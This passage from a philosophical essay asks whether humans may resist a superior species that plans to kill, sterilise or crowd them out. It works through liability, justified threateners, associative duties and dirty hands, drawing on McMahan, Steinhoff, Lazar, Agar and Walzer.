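This is the replacers' best argument, and it may work against some people. On the responsibility account, adults who knowingly carry on with a way of life that harms others could be liable to defensive harm. They might protest that each of them contributes very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which 110 people each pour a litre of water into a bath where a villain is holding someone down, and a hundred litres are enough to drown him. No single helper makes a difference, but it seems permissible for the victim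 to kill one of them if he can't escape otherwise. But several philosophers think that civilians who pay taxes towards an unjust war contribute too little to be fair targets. Most humans are probably more like the taxpayers than the helpers, who can see the man drowning.

In any case, the argument doesn't apply to everyone. Babies and self-sufficient hermits, for example, have harmed nobody. Suppose, generously, that all adults are liable and that two billion of the ten billion humans are children. The replacers would then need a lesser-evil justification only for killing the children, and they would save 150 beings for each child killed. That is five times the previous ratio but still well short of McMahan's thousand.

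McMahan also thinks liability comes in degrees, so people who bear only a little responsibility for a threat are liable to less harm than those who bear a lot. Someone who has merely gone along with an unjust way of life might be liable to lose some property, or even the chance to have children, without being liable to be killed. The replacers could therefore more easily defend taking land and fuel from adults than killing them.

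### Whether a higher moral status would change this

All of this assumes that killing a human is as hard to justify as killing a replacer. That may be false if the replacers surpass humans by as much as humans surpass sheep. Savulescu only asserted that smarter people have more of a right to live, but Agar has an argument for a similar conclusion. His argument is about "post-persons", enhanced descendants of humans who would have a higher moral status than ordinary persons.

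Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Agar thinks that mental capacities explain these differences and that such capacities have no upper limit. Since we already know of three levels, it would be surprising if there were no higher one. He grants that nobody can say what the next level would consist in, but he thinks this is to be expected, because people could fully understand the relevant kind of reasoning only if they were capable of it, and then they would be post-persons.

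Agar then asks what post-persons could rightly do to the rest of us. People feed carrots to rabbits and do painful experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. At each level, it seems permissible to sacrifice lower beings to *benefit* higher ones, not merely to save them from disaster. Perhaps the only reason humans may not be used this way is that nothing ranks above them. If so, post-persons could sacrifice humans to seize supreme opportunities, and humans would have no grounds for complaint. Agar concludes that people should never create such beings.

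If the replacers had this sort of status, they might be justified even in the better-lives version. But a simpler explanation of why people may not be used for experiments is that they can reason, make plans and demand a justification for what others do to them. They would keep these abilities if post-persons appeared. It would be strange if someone could be used in lethal research because a cleverer being had been born on another planet. Agar considers this explanation and rejects it because of the pattern among rocks, animals and persons. But three levels are weak evidence of a pattern, and nothing in the lower two could object to how it is treated.

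Allen Buchanan, whom Agar is answering, denies that there is any level above persons. In his view, being a person is like passing a threshold, and improving the abilities of someone who has passed it produces an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being. McMahan suspects Buchanan is right about simple improvements, but thinks quite new capacities, such as experiencing other people's mental states directly, might make a difference. He finds the idea that the only important threshold lies just below us "too congenial to be true". A later paper, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that philosophers who base moral status on respect for persons are committed to a higher threshold for radically enhanced persons.

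Even if McMahan is right, his numbers would not help the replacers much. If it takes a thousand ordinary lives to justify killing one innocent person, he thinks it might take 950 or 900 of the higher lives. At 900 to one, killing ten billion humans would require saving nine trillion others instead of ten trillion. McMahan also considers only cases in which killing *saves* others, so on his view higher status makes killing slightly easier to justify in an emergency, but no easier to justify for supreme opportunities.

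Agar suggests that people should defer to cognitively superior beings about moral status, as students of mathematics defer to better mathematicians. Critics have doubted that expertise can settle moral questions in this way. Another objection is that the usual examples of moral progress, the abolition of slavery and the extension of rights to women, reduced the number of ranks into which people sorted one another. A wiser species might have gone further and concluded that no person ranks above any other.

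Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them must be wrong. Agar predicts that post-persons would leave humans worse off, as humans have left monkeys worse off. Douglas replies that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons do only what is morally justified, and morality may require them to compensate those they harm. Even if humans were left worse off, the value of the new lives might outweigh this. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only animals. The animals would suffer as a result, but it is not clear that the observer should leave persons out.

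Douglas's example shows at most that it can be right to *create* beings whose presence is bad for others. The claim that those beings may then eliminate the others goes further, and his point about compensation counts against it, because nobody can compensate an extinct species.

Higher status also adds little support to the better-lives version. Agar describes post-persons as "especially morally needy beings" and says that we can avoid creating their needs by not creating post-persons. By the same reasoning, the replacers' unborn children have no needs yet, however high their status would be.

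### Crowding-out and the three cases

The crowding-out case is the hardest to classify, because it is unclear whether the replacers would threaten anyone. If living people don't own the resources that the replacers take, no one alive loses anything they had a right to. The replacers would be like a supermarket that opens near a family shop and eventually puts it out of business.

Quinn's distinction matters here too. In the better-lives version, the replacers want the resources for their own use. If humanity's descendants learned to live on much less, the replacers would have no reason to mind, so the end of humanity would be a side effect. In the harm version, the replacers take the resources to make humanity dwindle, which is more like a siege than like competition. If the descendants managed to survive, the plan would fail unless the replacers took still more from them.

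According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich hold that people can be liable to defensive harm for acting wrongly even when they wrong nobody in particular, and so violate nobody's rights. Someone who thinks it wrong to end the human line could therefore count the replacers as liable to defensive harm in the crowding-out case. But the same idea could be used against the resisters. If people have a duty, owed to nobody in particular, to make room for better lives, then humans who stay where they are would also be acting wrongly, and the replacers could claim to be the ones entitled to use force.

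The table leaves out both this view and the possibility of a higher moral status. "Wrongful" means only that the replacers lack a justification, so they may still be blameless.

| Case | Better-lives version | Harm version |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Wrongful threat: they kill people to secure a gain, and prevent no greater harm | Wrongful threat to children and others who are not liable, unless the harm prevented is enormous and no gentler method would work |
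| Sterilising | Wrongful threat to the right of living people to control their own bodies | Possibly a justified threat, since each person loses less than a life, but not if crowding-out would work as well |
| Crowding-out | Probably a competitor and not a threat, unless living people own what the replacers take | Probably justified, since living people lose little and the harm prevented is great |

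## Which forms of resistance are permitted, and to whom

If the replacers are wrongful threats, people may fight them much as they may fight any other unjustified attacker, using no more force than they need. It is harder to say what people may do if the replacers are justified. Suppose that removing humanity would prevent so much harm that the replacers have a lesser-evil justification for it, and that no gentler method would work. They would then be committing a justified wrong, which would make them what McMahan calls justified threateners.

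### The bombers and the villagers

In *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* (2014), McMahan imagines a crew of five airmen fighting in a just war of humanitarian intervention. If they bomb a military target, they will save 100 innocent civilians whom enemy soldiers would otherwise kill. The civilians are strangers to the airmen, and nothing else would save any of them. But the target is on the border of a neutral country, and the explosion would hurl debris onto a village on the other side, killing its five inhabitants. The villagers are recluses with no special ties to one another. Both the airmen and the villagers know all the facts. The villagers could shoot the plane down with an anti-aircraft gun before it drops its bomb.

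McMahan stipulates that the airmen are justified. They would save twenty people for each person they killed, whereas the engineer who diverts the trolley saves only five. The airmen create a new threat while the engineer redirects an existing one, but McMahan suspects that this difference matters less than the airmen's better ratio. He also stipulates that the villagers would have no duty to bring about their own deaths to save the 100.

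Most people McMahan has discussed the case with think the villagers may fire. The Winter War between the Soviet Union and Finland seems to support this view. The Soviet Union needed a section of Finnish territory to defend Leningrad against the Nazis, and offered Finland a larger area of Soviet land in exchange. When the Finns refused, the Soviets went to war to take the territory. McMahan supposes, for the sake of argument, that the Finns were free to refuse but that the Soviets had a compelling lesser-evil justification for the war. The Soviets' fears for Leningrad were well founded, since more than a million civilians and a million soldiers died in the later siege. Yet almost everyone outside the Soviet Union admired the Finns for fighting.

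The people who admired the Finns presumably saw Stalin as an ordinary aggressor, and few would have agreed that he was justified. So we can't infer from their admiration what they would have thought of a small country that fought an invader it knew to be in the right.

### Why McMahan changed his mind

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, defended the common view, using a version with a single pilot. He argued that the pilot is not liable to defensive harm, because nobody loses rights merely by acting justifiably. But people don't always have to submit to being wronged, even by someone who is justified, so the civilians may shoot. Doing so would wrong the pilot, so he may kill them first. On his view, outsiders must stay neutral, and only the people whose rights the pilot would infringe may kill him to prevent a justified act.

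McMahan still thinks that justification excludes liability. If the airmen were liable, he argues, they would have no right to defend themselves against the villagers, and any disinterested stranger would be permitted to kill them on the villagers' behalf, as would the enemy soldiers whose crimes made the raid necessary. He finds all of this implausible.

He has given up the idea that the villagers may kill people who are not liable. That would require an agent-relative permission, one the villagers have because their own lives are at stake. McMahan objects that any such permission would cover too much. Suppose a murderer is chasing you and you can escape only across a narrow, wobbly footbridge where a stranger is sitting. Hardly anyone thinks you may shake the bridge until she falls off. But the airmen are no more liable than she is, and you would not be using her, since you would escape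 just as easily if she weren't there. A permission strong enough to let the villagers kill the airmen would therefore let you kill her too.

It might even let the villagers kill more people than they save. If the villagers may intentionally kill five airmen to save themselves, and intended killing is harder to justify than killing as a side effect, then it seems permissible for them to stop the plane in a way that spares the airmen but kills six bystanders as a side effect, which few people would accept.

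Quong replies that the stranger has a prior claim to the space on the bridge, so anyone who takes it from her is using something of hers. McMahan answers that nobody acquires such a claim by sitting on a public bridge, and that even the bridge's owner would not be permitted to shake her off it.

The airmen still differ from the stranger in that they are about to kill the villagers. McMahan treats this as irrelevant once he has argued that the airmen are not liable. The bridge will not persuade someone who thinks people may do more to the source of a threat than to a bystander, whoever is in the right. McMahan doesn't claim that his arguments are decisive.

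### What the villagers may still do

Suppose the villagers also have a remote control that can jam the plane's bomb doors. Using it would hurt nobody on board, but the 100 civilians would die. McMahan thinks the villagers may use it. He compares them to the workman on the side track, who would surely have no duty to turn the trolley onto himself. If the workman had a device that could lock the engineer's switch, it seems he would also be permitted to use it.

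The villagers' action would leave far more people dead than it saved, so McMahan has to explain why it isn't disproportionate. He imagines that you are being attacked by a murderer who is also a surgeon, and who will perform two operations tomorrow that nobody else can do. You may kill him in self-defence even though his two patients will die, but you may not defend yourself with a grenade that would kill two bystanders. McMahan infers that a death counts for less against an act when the act prevents someone from being rescued than when it kills them.

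If the airmen were going to save enough people, the villagers would have to leave the doors alone and die. McMahan doesn't say how many would be enough, but assumes it is more than 100. He adds that some number might even require the villagers to actively give up their lives, and leaves open whether that number is larger.

A neutral party with the same remote control may not use it, because someone with no stake in the matter may not save five people when 100 others would die as a result. Such a person might even be permitted to stop the villagers from jamming the doors, though not by killing them. McMahan therefore does accept a limited agent-relative permission, under which people may prevent a rescue to save their own lives but may not kill the rescuers.

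### The case for shooting back

The philosophers Adam Hosein and Uwe Steinhoff hold that the airmen are liable. In *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, Steinhoff (2016) points out that the villagers infringe nobody's rights by living in their village, whereas the airmen are about to infringe theirs. McMahan accepts that the villagers have done nothing to forfeit their right to life. Steinhoff replies that they have done nothing to forfeit their right of self-defence either, and that McMahan doesn't explain why they lose only the second right. In *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors*, Steinhoff (2014) adds that a pilot, unlike Nozick's stranger falling down the well, can turn back, and that the pilot himself forces people to choose between his life and theirs.

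McMahan objected that if the airmen were liable to be killed, they would not be permitted to defend themselves and any stranger would be permitted to kill them. Steinhoff denies both. He argues that the airmen may shoot back because their mission is important enough to justify it, although they have no *right* to do so. Strangers still need a reason to kill someone who lacks a right against being killed, just as a person needs a reason to cut down a 500-year-old oak, which has no right against being cut down. The villagers' relatives have a reason to shoot down the plane, but a neutral stranger does not, because he ought to care just as much about the 100 as about the villagers.

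This seems a good answer about neutral strangers, but it is less satisfying about the enemy soldiers, some of whom might have relatives in the village. McMahan tries to isolate their case by supposing that they have repented and will spare the 100 whatever happens, but cannot tell the airmen so. He thinks it would still be wrong for the soldiers to shoot down the plane to save the village. Steinhoff replies that if the 100 are already safe, the raid is unnecessary and the airmen are no longer justified. Steinhoff appears to be right, so the variation doesn't help McMahan.

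The two also disagree about compensation. In McMahan's example, a passer-by finds a diabetic in a coma, breaks into a house and takes insulin to save the diabetic's life. She is justified, but she would legally have to pay for the insulin, and many people think she would morally have to as well. Critics ask why justification should exempt the airmen from defensive harm if it doesn't exempt her from paying.

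McMahan answers that making the passer-by pay afterwards does not stop her from saving a life, whereas allowing the owner to fight her off would. He also suggests that she may not owe anything, because it would be fairer for the diabetic, who gained from the theft, to pay for the insulin, or for everyone to contribute to a common fund. Even if the insulin had been so precious that the owner had no duty to give it up, McMahan thinks the owner would have been permitted to stop her only by means that did not seriously harm her.

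Steinhoff says the owner must let her through because a life is at stake and he stands to lose only some insulin, not because her action is justified. To show this, he supposes that she spitefully takes a far more expensive dose when a cheap one would do, and that there is no time to exchange it. She is now acting unjustifiably, yet the owner still may not stop her. The villagers, by contrast, would lose their lives. Steinhoff thinks a threshold separates property from life and limb, and cites the view in German law that innocent people cannot reasonably be expected to give up their lives or bodily integrity for strangers.

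He seems to win this exchange, at least in that a case about stolen medicine cannot settle what people may do to save their lives. But the exchange doesn't show that the airmen are liable, and it leaves both sides with their original intuitions about the village.

Steinhoff (2014) gives another example in *Shalom on the Impermissibility of Self-Defense against the Tactical Bomber*. Hostile aliens will wipe out humanity unless a man called Bill tries his best to kill Jane and her five children, but the aliens don't care whether he succeeds. Bill may try, since Jane's family would die anyway if he didn't, and Jane may obviously kill him to protect them. People can therefore be permitted to resist a justified attack. However, Jane's resistance harms only Bill, because humanity is safe as soon as he has tried, whereas 100 people die if the villagers resist.

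In the same paper, Steinhoff says that harvesting one person's organs might become right if it would save thousands or millions of people, but that the victim would still have no duty to let it happen. On this view, unlike McMahan's, a person would never be obliged to stop defending their own life, however many other lives were at stake.

Steinhoff counts only two other philosophers, Stephen Shalom and Victor Tadros, who agree with McMahan that the villagers may not fire. Tadros objects that it is unjust to let people settle conflicts by force, because that favours the strong. Even if this is right in general, it seems a poor reason to forbid the resisters from using force. The replacers are much stronger, and a rule that stopped only humans from using force would favour them even more.

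### Hiding, disabling and killing

If the villagers may jam the bomb doors, a family may surely hide from the replacers in a cave. They may also make themselves conspicuous. In an example from Steinhoff's *Why We Shouldn't Reject Conflicts* (2014), a bear is chasing you, and my father can save you by setting off an explosion that will also crush my arm. He will do it unless he sees me, and he will see me only if I wave. Steinhoff thinks it implausible that I must keep still. By the same reasoning, people have no duty to stay out of the replacers' sight. Since the replacers are kind, people might save themselves by standing in plain view with their children and making the replacers look at them.

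The comparison with the villagers doesn't fit some people, though. The villagers don't endanger the 100 civilians, whereas in the harm version of replacement, humans are the danger. Adults who knowingly go on harming others are therefore more like the enemy soldiers. They can't claim a villager's permission to thwart a rescue, because the victims need rescuing from them. Children and harmless hermits can claim it, and a family who hid and lived harmlessly would have a much better case than one who hid to carry on as before.

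Disabling the replacers' equipment is like jamming the doors. People could corrupt the software that releases the gas, or drain the fuel from ships still on the ground. Stranding a ship in deep space would not be harmless, because its crew would suffocate. Whether people may disable the equipment depends on how many others will suffer as a result, and this makes resistance harder to justify here than in the airmen's case.

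The airmen kill as a side effect, so saving twenty lives for each one they take is enough to justify them. The replacers kill people in order to be rid of them, which is harder to justify and might require a ratio closer to McMahan's thousand to one. In the invented example, the harm prevented would have to rise from 300 units to 2,000 before the replacers saved a thousand beings for each of the two billion children they killed. Sabotage would then lead to the loss of a thousand lives for every child it saved, fifty times as many as jamming the doors. The replacers might therefore become justified only when so much was at stake that humans were no longer permitted to stop them, even harmlessly.

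Nobody knows whether this is so, because the limit is unknown. In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, the philosopher Seth Lazar considers how many lives a person must be able to save before morality requires them to sacrifice their own. He finds "many thousands" plausible, but suspects that this answer may just be selfishness and that the true number may be as low as twenty or thirty. The saboteurs may go ahead if the number is many thousands, but not if it is twenty or thirty, in which case the villagers would be close to the limit too.

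McMahan would forbid people to kill justified replacers, and Steinhoff would allow it to those whose lives are in danger. Turning the replacers' own weapon back on them is an intermediate case. McMahan supposes that the bomb has already fallen, and that the villagers can keep the debris off their houses only by deflecting it into the plane. He is unsure whether they may do this, and more doubtful that they may steer the plane into the debris to use the airmen as a shield. One argument for deflecting the debris is that soldiers have a professional duty to accept risks to spare bystanders. But the American military manual McMahan quotes does not require soldiers to forfeit their lives, and the replacers may not be soldiers at all.

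People who blew the gas back towards the replacers' camp would have a weaker case than these villagers. The 100 are already safe by the time the debris is in the air, so the villagers can save themselves without undoing any good. Humanity as a whole cannot save itself that way in the harm version, because its survival is what the replacers need to prevent.

Whichever philosopher is right about killing, people should use the mildest method of resistance that works. A family who can hide doesn't need to sabotage anything, and saboteurs who can disable an unattended ship have no excuse for blowing up a crowded one.

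### Resisters who are not in danger

In the killing case, every living human is in the villagers' position and may do whatever self-defence allows. But people in a resistance movement rarely defend only themselves. Parents would be fighting for their children, and some volunteers might be in no danger. Suppose the replacers spare the crew of a distant space station, who will never have descendants and can live there for the rest of their lives. If the crew fly home to fight, they cannot claim self-defence.

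McMahan thinks that even a mother who defends her son needs a permission of her own. The boy's permission to save himself comes from his relation to himself, so it doesn't extend to other people. Hers would be an associative permission, which comes from her relationship to him. She might therefore be permitted, or even obliged, to kill a justified threatener to save her son, even if he had no right to kill the threatener himself.

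This would make loyalty much more powerful than extra weight on one's own side, and Lazar argues for it using three cases about meteors. In the first, a woman with a missile launcher can deflect a meteor that is about to kill five people, but it will then land on a bystander. Like most people, Lazar thinks she may deflect it. In the second, one meteor is heading for five strangers and another for her daughter, and she can deflect only one, into an empty field. Lazar thinks she must save her daughter. In the third, the only meteor is heading for her daughter, and she can deflect it only onto a bystander.

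Lazar concludes that she may do that too. If saving the five matters more than not killing the bystander, and saving her daughter matters more than saving the five, then saving her daughter matters more than not killing the bystander. He illustrates this with arbitrary numbers. The woman's reasons to save her daughter add up to 1,100, her reasons to save the five to 1,050, and her reasons not to kill the bystander to 1,000.

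The argument depends on why she may save her daughter in the second case. If it is because she owes her daughter more than she owes the five, the conclusion follows. But it may only be that a mother is not required to make such a sacrifice for strangers, and this would not show that she may kill one. Lazar admits that readers who take the second view may remain unconvinced. Steinhoff avoids the problem with an example in which you kill someone whatever you do. You lose control of your car and will hit ten children unless you steer left into one child or right into another. One of the two is your daughter. Hardly anyone thinks you have to toss a coin. This shows that a parent's loyalty can affect whom one may kill, but not that it can make killing permissible when the alternative is to kill nobody.

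McMahan, in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, is willing to believe that a parent may sometimes kill a bystander as a side effect of saving a child, even where the child could not permissibly do so to save himself. But he doubts that the argument applies to much actual fighting. In the example, a woman redirects a meteor that was already falling, whereas soldiers nearly always create new threats. Foot noticed that this difference seems to matter. Most people accept diverting a trolley to save five people, but they think doctors may not release a gas that will kill one patient, even if that is the only way to save five others. Soldiers also kill their enemies intentionally. And an enemy who is fighting justly is not a mere bystander, because whoever kills him also prevents him from achieving a just aim. These points all count against parents who shoot at justified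 replacers.

In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar denies that there is a sharp moral line between intended and unintended killing. Killings of people who are not liable can be more or less wrongful for many reasons, and he thinks associative duties can justify the less wrongful ones. These include killings of combatants, even those on the just side, because they chose to put themselves in danger and can fight back. If Lazar is right, a father could have a case for killing the crew of an armed replacer ship that was about to kill his children, but not for killing replacers' children or the unarmed settlers who followed the ships. McMahan finds the point about fighting back implausible, since it suggests that it is worse to shoot a just soldier from a safe distance than to kill him in close combat.

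Lazar and McMahan both confine these permissions to close relationships. Lazar discusses lovers, friends, parents and children, and comrades-in-arms, and doesn't rely on any duty to compatriots as such. McMahan thinks a person may not kill a bystander to save a neighbour. Belonging to the same species is a weaker tie than being neighbours, so it can hardly be enough to permit such a killing.

Volunteers can't justify joining a wrongful fight by pointing to the strong ties they would soon form with other members of the resistance. McMahan points out that soldiers on an unjust side form these bonds by doing wrong together, and that a comrade who is himself liable to attack has little claim to a friend's protection.

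Steinhoff permits more resistance. He thinks people may sometimes shoot down justified bombers to defend friends or compatriots, and he also argues in support of volunteers. Suppose that 500 other villagers, each with an anti-aircraft gun, will try to defend the five. He says that on McMahan's view, all 500 make themselves liable by threatening airmen who are not liable, so the airmen could kill all of them to save 100 people. It is hard to believe that such a raid would still be justified. But the example doesn't show that the 500 are right to fire. Even if the volunteers were mistaken, the airmen might have to turn back because the raid would kill too many people.

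Steinhoff also argues that strong feeling is not enough. In one of his cases, you are so devoted to a rock star you have never met that you would die for him. A tiger is about to catch him because a faster man will reach the only boat first, so you shoot the faster man. Steinhoff says you have only a preference for the rock star, whereas a parent who saves a child has a duty to protect the child, even if he secretly wants the child dead. A volunteer whose loyalty to humanity consists in being willing to die for it looks much like the fan, unless human beings owe one another protection in something like the way compatriots may.

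Lazar suggests a better way to defend volunteers. He imagines a village of a hundred families with no government. Bandits attack, each with an innocent hostage tied to his horse, and the villagers fight to protect their own families, knowing they may hit the hostages. Afterwards they appoint their best fighters as a militia. When the bandits return, the militia may do on the families' behalf whatever the families would have been permitted to do themselves, just as a bailiff may collect a debt owed to someone else. On this account, the crew of the space station could fight if parents on Earth had asked them to. They would be carrying out the parents' duties, and their own loyalty to humanity would explain why they agreed to fight but would not justify the fighting.

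In the killing case, acts of resistance can be ranked from easiest to hardest to justify. The ranking assumes that the replacers are justified and that the people defended are not liable.

| Act | By those in danger | By their close relatives | By volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help, hiding or pleading | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Disabling equipment harmlessly | Permitted up to some number of lives lost | Probably permitted within a similar limit | Only on behalf of those who could do it themselves |
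| Turning the weapon back on the replacers | Uncertain | Somewhat easier to defend | Only on behalf of those who could do it themselves |
| Killing replacers intentionally | Steinhoff permits it, McMahan does not | Lazar might permit it against armed replacers | Steinhoff permits it only with a special tie, Lazar only on behalf of families |

### When no life is at stake

In the sterilising case, people stand to lose control over their own bodies and the chance to have children. The end of humanity is a further loss. A mother can fight for her daughter, but it isn't clear that anyone can fight in the same way for descendants who will never exist.

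Lazar's account offers little help here. He thinks people may kill to protect the vital interests of those they love, and being able to have children is presumably one of these. But his meteor cases compare one life with another, so they give no reason to think that a father may kill someone to save his daughter from sterilisation. Lazar also doubts that we owe it to our loved ones to protect goods such as democratic institutions or national territory, and says that his argument could not justify a war against an enemy who threatened only these. The continuation of the species seems closer to these goods than to the safety of a particular child.

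Defending one's body is easier to justify. Steinhoff puts bodily integrity on the same side of his threshold as life, so he would presumably let people fight off a justified steriliser with force proportionate to the injury. On all of these views, a woman who struggles free from the operating table and runs does nothing wrong. If she could escape only by killing the surgeon, McMahan would say she must not, because the surgeon is justified. Most people would let her kill a surgeon who was not justified, as they would let her kill a man about to maim her.

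If the stakes are measured in lives, sabotage is harder to defend here than in the killing case. In the invented figures, each sterilised person loses the equivalent of a tenth of a life, and the replacers prevent the loss of 30 lives for each person they sterilise. The ratio is 300 to one, compared with twenty to one for the villagers. But someone who treats bodily integrity as a right, as Steinhoff does, would not weigh the stakes this way. People also would not need to consider sabotage if they had an easier way to avoid the drug. If the replacers put it in the water supply, for example, collecting rainwater would be better than wrecking the pumping station.

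The seventy-year-old who never wanted children has almost nothing of her own to defend. She could hide a niece who asked for help, or guard the rainwater for a family down the road, but she would be acting on their behalf and would be permitted to do no more than they may do themselves.

In the crowding-out case, people have only land and fuel left to defend. Steinhoff argues against the rule that people may never resist a justified act, because it would require homeowners in rich countries to stand aside while burglars took their valuables to save the poor. But he also thinks the insulin's owner must let the passer-by take it, so he can't believe that people may always protect their property when lives depend on it. McMahan's view of the more precious insulin suggests that if the resisters have no duty to hand over their fuel, they may lock it up and hide the key but may not shoot the replacers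 who come to break the lock.

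## Whether resisting would be a case of dirty hands

Some acts of resistance would harm people who have done nothing to lose their rights. A bomb on a replacer ship could kill the crew's children, and if the replacers are justified, McMahan would say the crew have kept their rights too. If planting the bomb was nevertheless right, the person who planted it might have dirty hands.

### Walzer's politician

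Philosophers have discussed dirty hands mostly in connection with politicians. *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) surveys the work that followed Michael Walzer's article *Political Action* (1973). Walzer took the name from a play by Sartre, in which a Communist leader says he has plunged his hands in filth and blood and asks whether anyone can govern innocently, and Walzer thinks nobody can.

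In Walzer's main example, a politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. He travels to the colony's capital to negotiate and finds that terrorists have been attacking the city. His officials are holding a rebel leader who probably knows where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within twenty-four hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and said so angrily and often while running for office. He orders the man tortured anyway, to save people who might otherwise die.

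Walzer thinks the politician was right to give the order and is now guilty of a moral crime, so it would not be enough for him to feel sad. Augustine described a soldier who grieves over the killing he does in a just war, but didn't think the soldier had done anything wrong. The politician, however, has done wrong by his own principles, and his willingness to bear the guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is still a good man.

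On this view, the politician meets all the conditions for dirty hands, since he commits a serious wrong, is justified all things considered, and guilt is a fitting response. Walzer uses firing squads to explain what makes guilt fitting. Some of the rifles are commonly loaded with blanks so that none of the men knows whether he is an executioner. If the execution is not wrong, this is kind, because it spares innocent men a painful feeling. But suppose one man believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding political reason. If the chance that he fired a blank comforts him, he can't have seriously believed the prisoner was innocent.

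### Whether a right act can leave guilt behind

The philosopher Kai Nielsen thinks the politician should always choose the lesser of two evils and is guilty of nothing when he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes Nielsen calling the idea of dirty hands "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". He thinks the politician will probably feel guilty afterwards, but that people can feel guilty without being guilty. If Nielsen is right, no resister could have dirty hands, because each would either have done the right thing and be guilty of nothing, or simply have done wrong.

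In *Politics and Moral Character*, Bernard Williams observes that the correct answer to a moral problem in politics sometimes involves doing something that is still very disagreeable. Eggert quotes his warning that someone who refuses on moral grounds ever to do such things probably can't pursue even the moral ends of politics. Williams counts misleading the public, breaking promises and forming alliances with distasteful people as disagreeable, and puts the morally criminal acts under the heading of violence.

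Michael Stocker explains how an act can be right and still leave the person who did it with something to answer for. He calls his explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, double-counting. When a politician is deciding whether to torture someone to save lives, the wrongness of torture counts once, and the lives outweigh it. It counts again when people judge what he did, even though that judgment no longer guides anyone's action. Stocker thinks this happens throughout ordinary life. A father who misses his daughter's wedding to drive an injured stranger to hospital may know both that he would do it again and that he let her down.

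Eggert replies to sceptics such as Nielsen that a lesser-evil justification comes from the people the act saves and has nothing to do with the victim's rights. Turning the trolley saves five people, but it does not weaken the workman's right to live. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by defining rights very narrowly, so that nobody has a right against a harm that someone is justified in inflicting. Eggert objects that people would then have to decide what was permissible before they knew what rights anyone had, so rights could no longer help them decide.

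Nielsen is right that feeling guilty proves nothing, as the firing squad case shows. But he assumes that once people have decided an act was right, they have nothing more to ask about it. Anyone who thinks the engineer owes the workman's family an apology rejects that assumption.

### The usual pattern reversed

Even if dirty hands are possible, the loyal resister is an odd candidate. Walzer's politician harms one person to save many, while the resister harms people and brings about the worse outcome. Walzer limits his problem to crimes that ought to be committed, and he sets aside "cruelty directed at bad ends". Human survival is hardly a bad end in the ordinary sense. But the politician was right to order torture because of the good it would do, and resisters who accept the stipulation that resisting makes the outcome worse can't justify their own acts that way.

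Suppose the politician's prisoner were an innocent engineer who has time to defuse either the bombs in three distant streets or the one bomb in the politician's own street. The engineer intends to save the three. If the politician has him tortured until he agrees to save the one, most people will say that the politician did wrong, not that he did the right thing and must now live with the guilt. They may find it easier to forgive him if his children were asleep in that street. Resistance in the harm version of the invented example has the same proportions, since it preserves 100 units of human life while others lose 300.

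A defender might reply that loyalty is already part of the standard cases. Politicians act on behalf of their own people, and Eggert may well be right to suspect that their special responsibility for results comes from associative obligations. But in Walzer's example, the politician's loyalty and the number of lives at stake both favour giving the order. In the example of the engineer they conflict, and loyalty doesn't seem to be enough.

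Walzer also discusses a suggestion he attributes to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people who do terrible things for a good cause feel guilty only because they can't be sure the good will come, and can stop feeling guilty if it does. Walzer rejects this because he thinks only the victims could absolve them. The resisters couldn't take comfort from the suggestion anyway, because they know beforehand that resisting will lead to a worse outcome.

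The replacers fit Walzer's description much better. In the harm version they would kill children who have harmed nobody, to prevent a much greater evil. If the evil was great enough to justify this, they would be doing the right thing while still wronging their victims terribly. Replacers as good as Williams's aliens ought to know this, and if the killing didn't trouble them afterward, people would have reason to doubt that they were so good.

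A human leader who surrendered humanity for the greater good would be an even better example of dirty hands. A president who was convinced by the replacers' case and gave them the codes that switch off Earth's defences would betray people who trusted her to protect them, for the sake of strangers. Lisa Tessman analyses dirty hands using Thomas Nagel's contrast between agent-relative and agent-neutral perspectives. The president's agent-relative duty is to protect her citizens, but from an agent-neutral perspective she should give them up. Her act would still have to be right to count as dirty hands. In the better-lives version she prevents no greater harm, so she has no lesser-evil justification for helping to kill her own people.

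This also means that the reversal is less complete in the better-lives version. Suppose a resistance commander captures a replacer cook who has had no part in the killing but has seen where the gas is stored. By ordering his torture, she could save ten billion people. The outcome would still be impartially worse, because 100 billion happier replacers would never live, but they would not exist to suffer the loss. If only the prevention of greater *harm* can justify sacrificing an innocent person, as McMahan says most people believe, then the commander has the same justification as Walzer's politician, and the same guilt. But she doesn't need loyalty to justify her order, since a visitor from a third species with no stake in the matter could have given it for the same reason.

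Walzer would want the commander to be punished for what she did. He is attracted to the view he finds in *The Just Assassins*, Albert Camus's play about Russian terrorists who kill and then accept their own execution as completing the act. Politicians are seldom punished this way, so Walzer wishes there were some way to honour them for the good they did and punish them for the wrong. The commander could offer to stand trial before the cook's people. Critics object that it is unfair to punish someone for doing what she had to do, and the objection seems stronger against a prison sentence than against a public apology.

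People fighting for an unjust cause may sometimes be justified in a particular act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Cécile Fabre's work on spying. A country planning an unjust war has no right to spy on its victim's computer facilities to help it attack them. But if spying might reveal that a facility is civilian and should be spared, Fabre thinks the country may have a duty to spy, although a "moral taint" remains because it shouldn't be planning the war at all. Resisters who had no right to attack a fleet might likewise do well to find out which ships carried children. Their conduct would then be less bad, though the attack would still be wrong.

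### Whom the resisters wrong

Resisters do not wrong every replacer they harm. If the replacers are wrongful threats and have lost their rights by attacking, resisters who kill them in necessary self-defence do not wrong them. A woman who has shot one may sleep badly for years, but like soldiers who take part in a rightful execution, she has wronged no one, and her friends should try to comfort her. The commander's cook and the settlers' children have not lost their rights by attacking, so resisters who harm them do wrong them.

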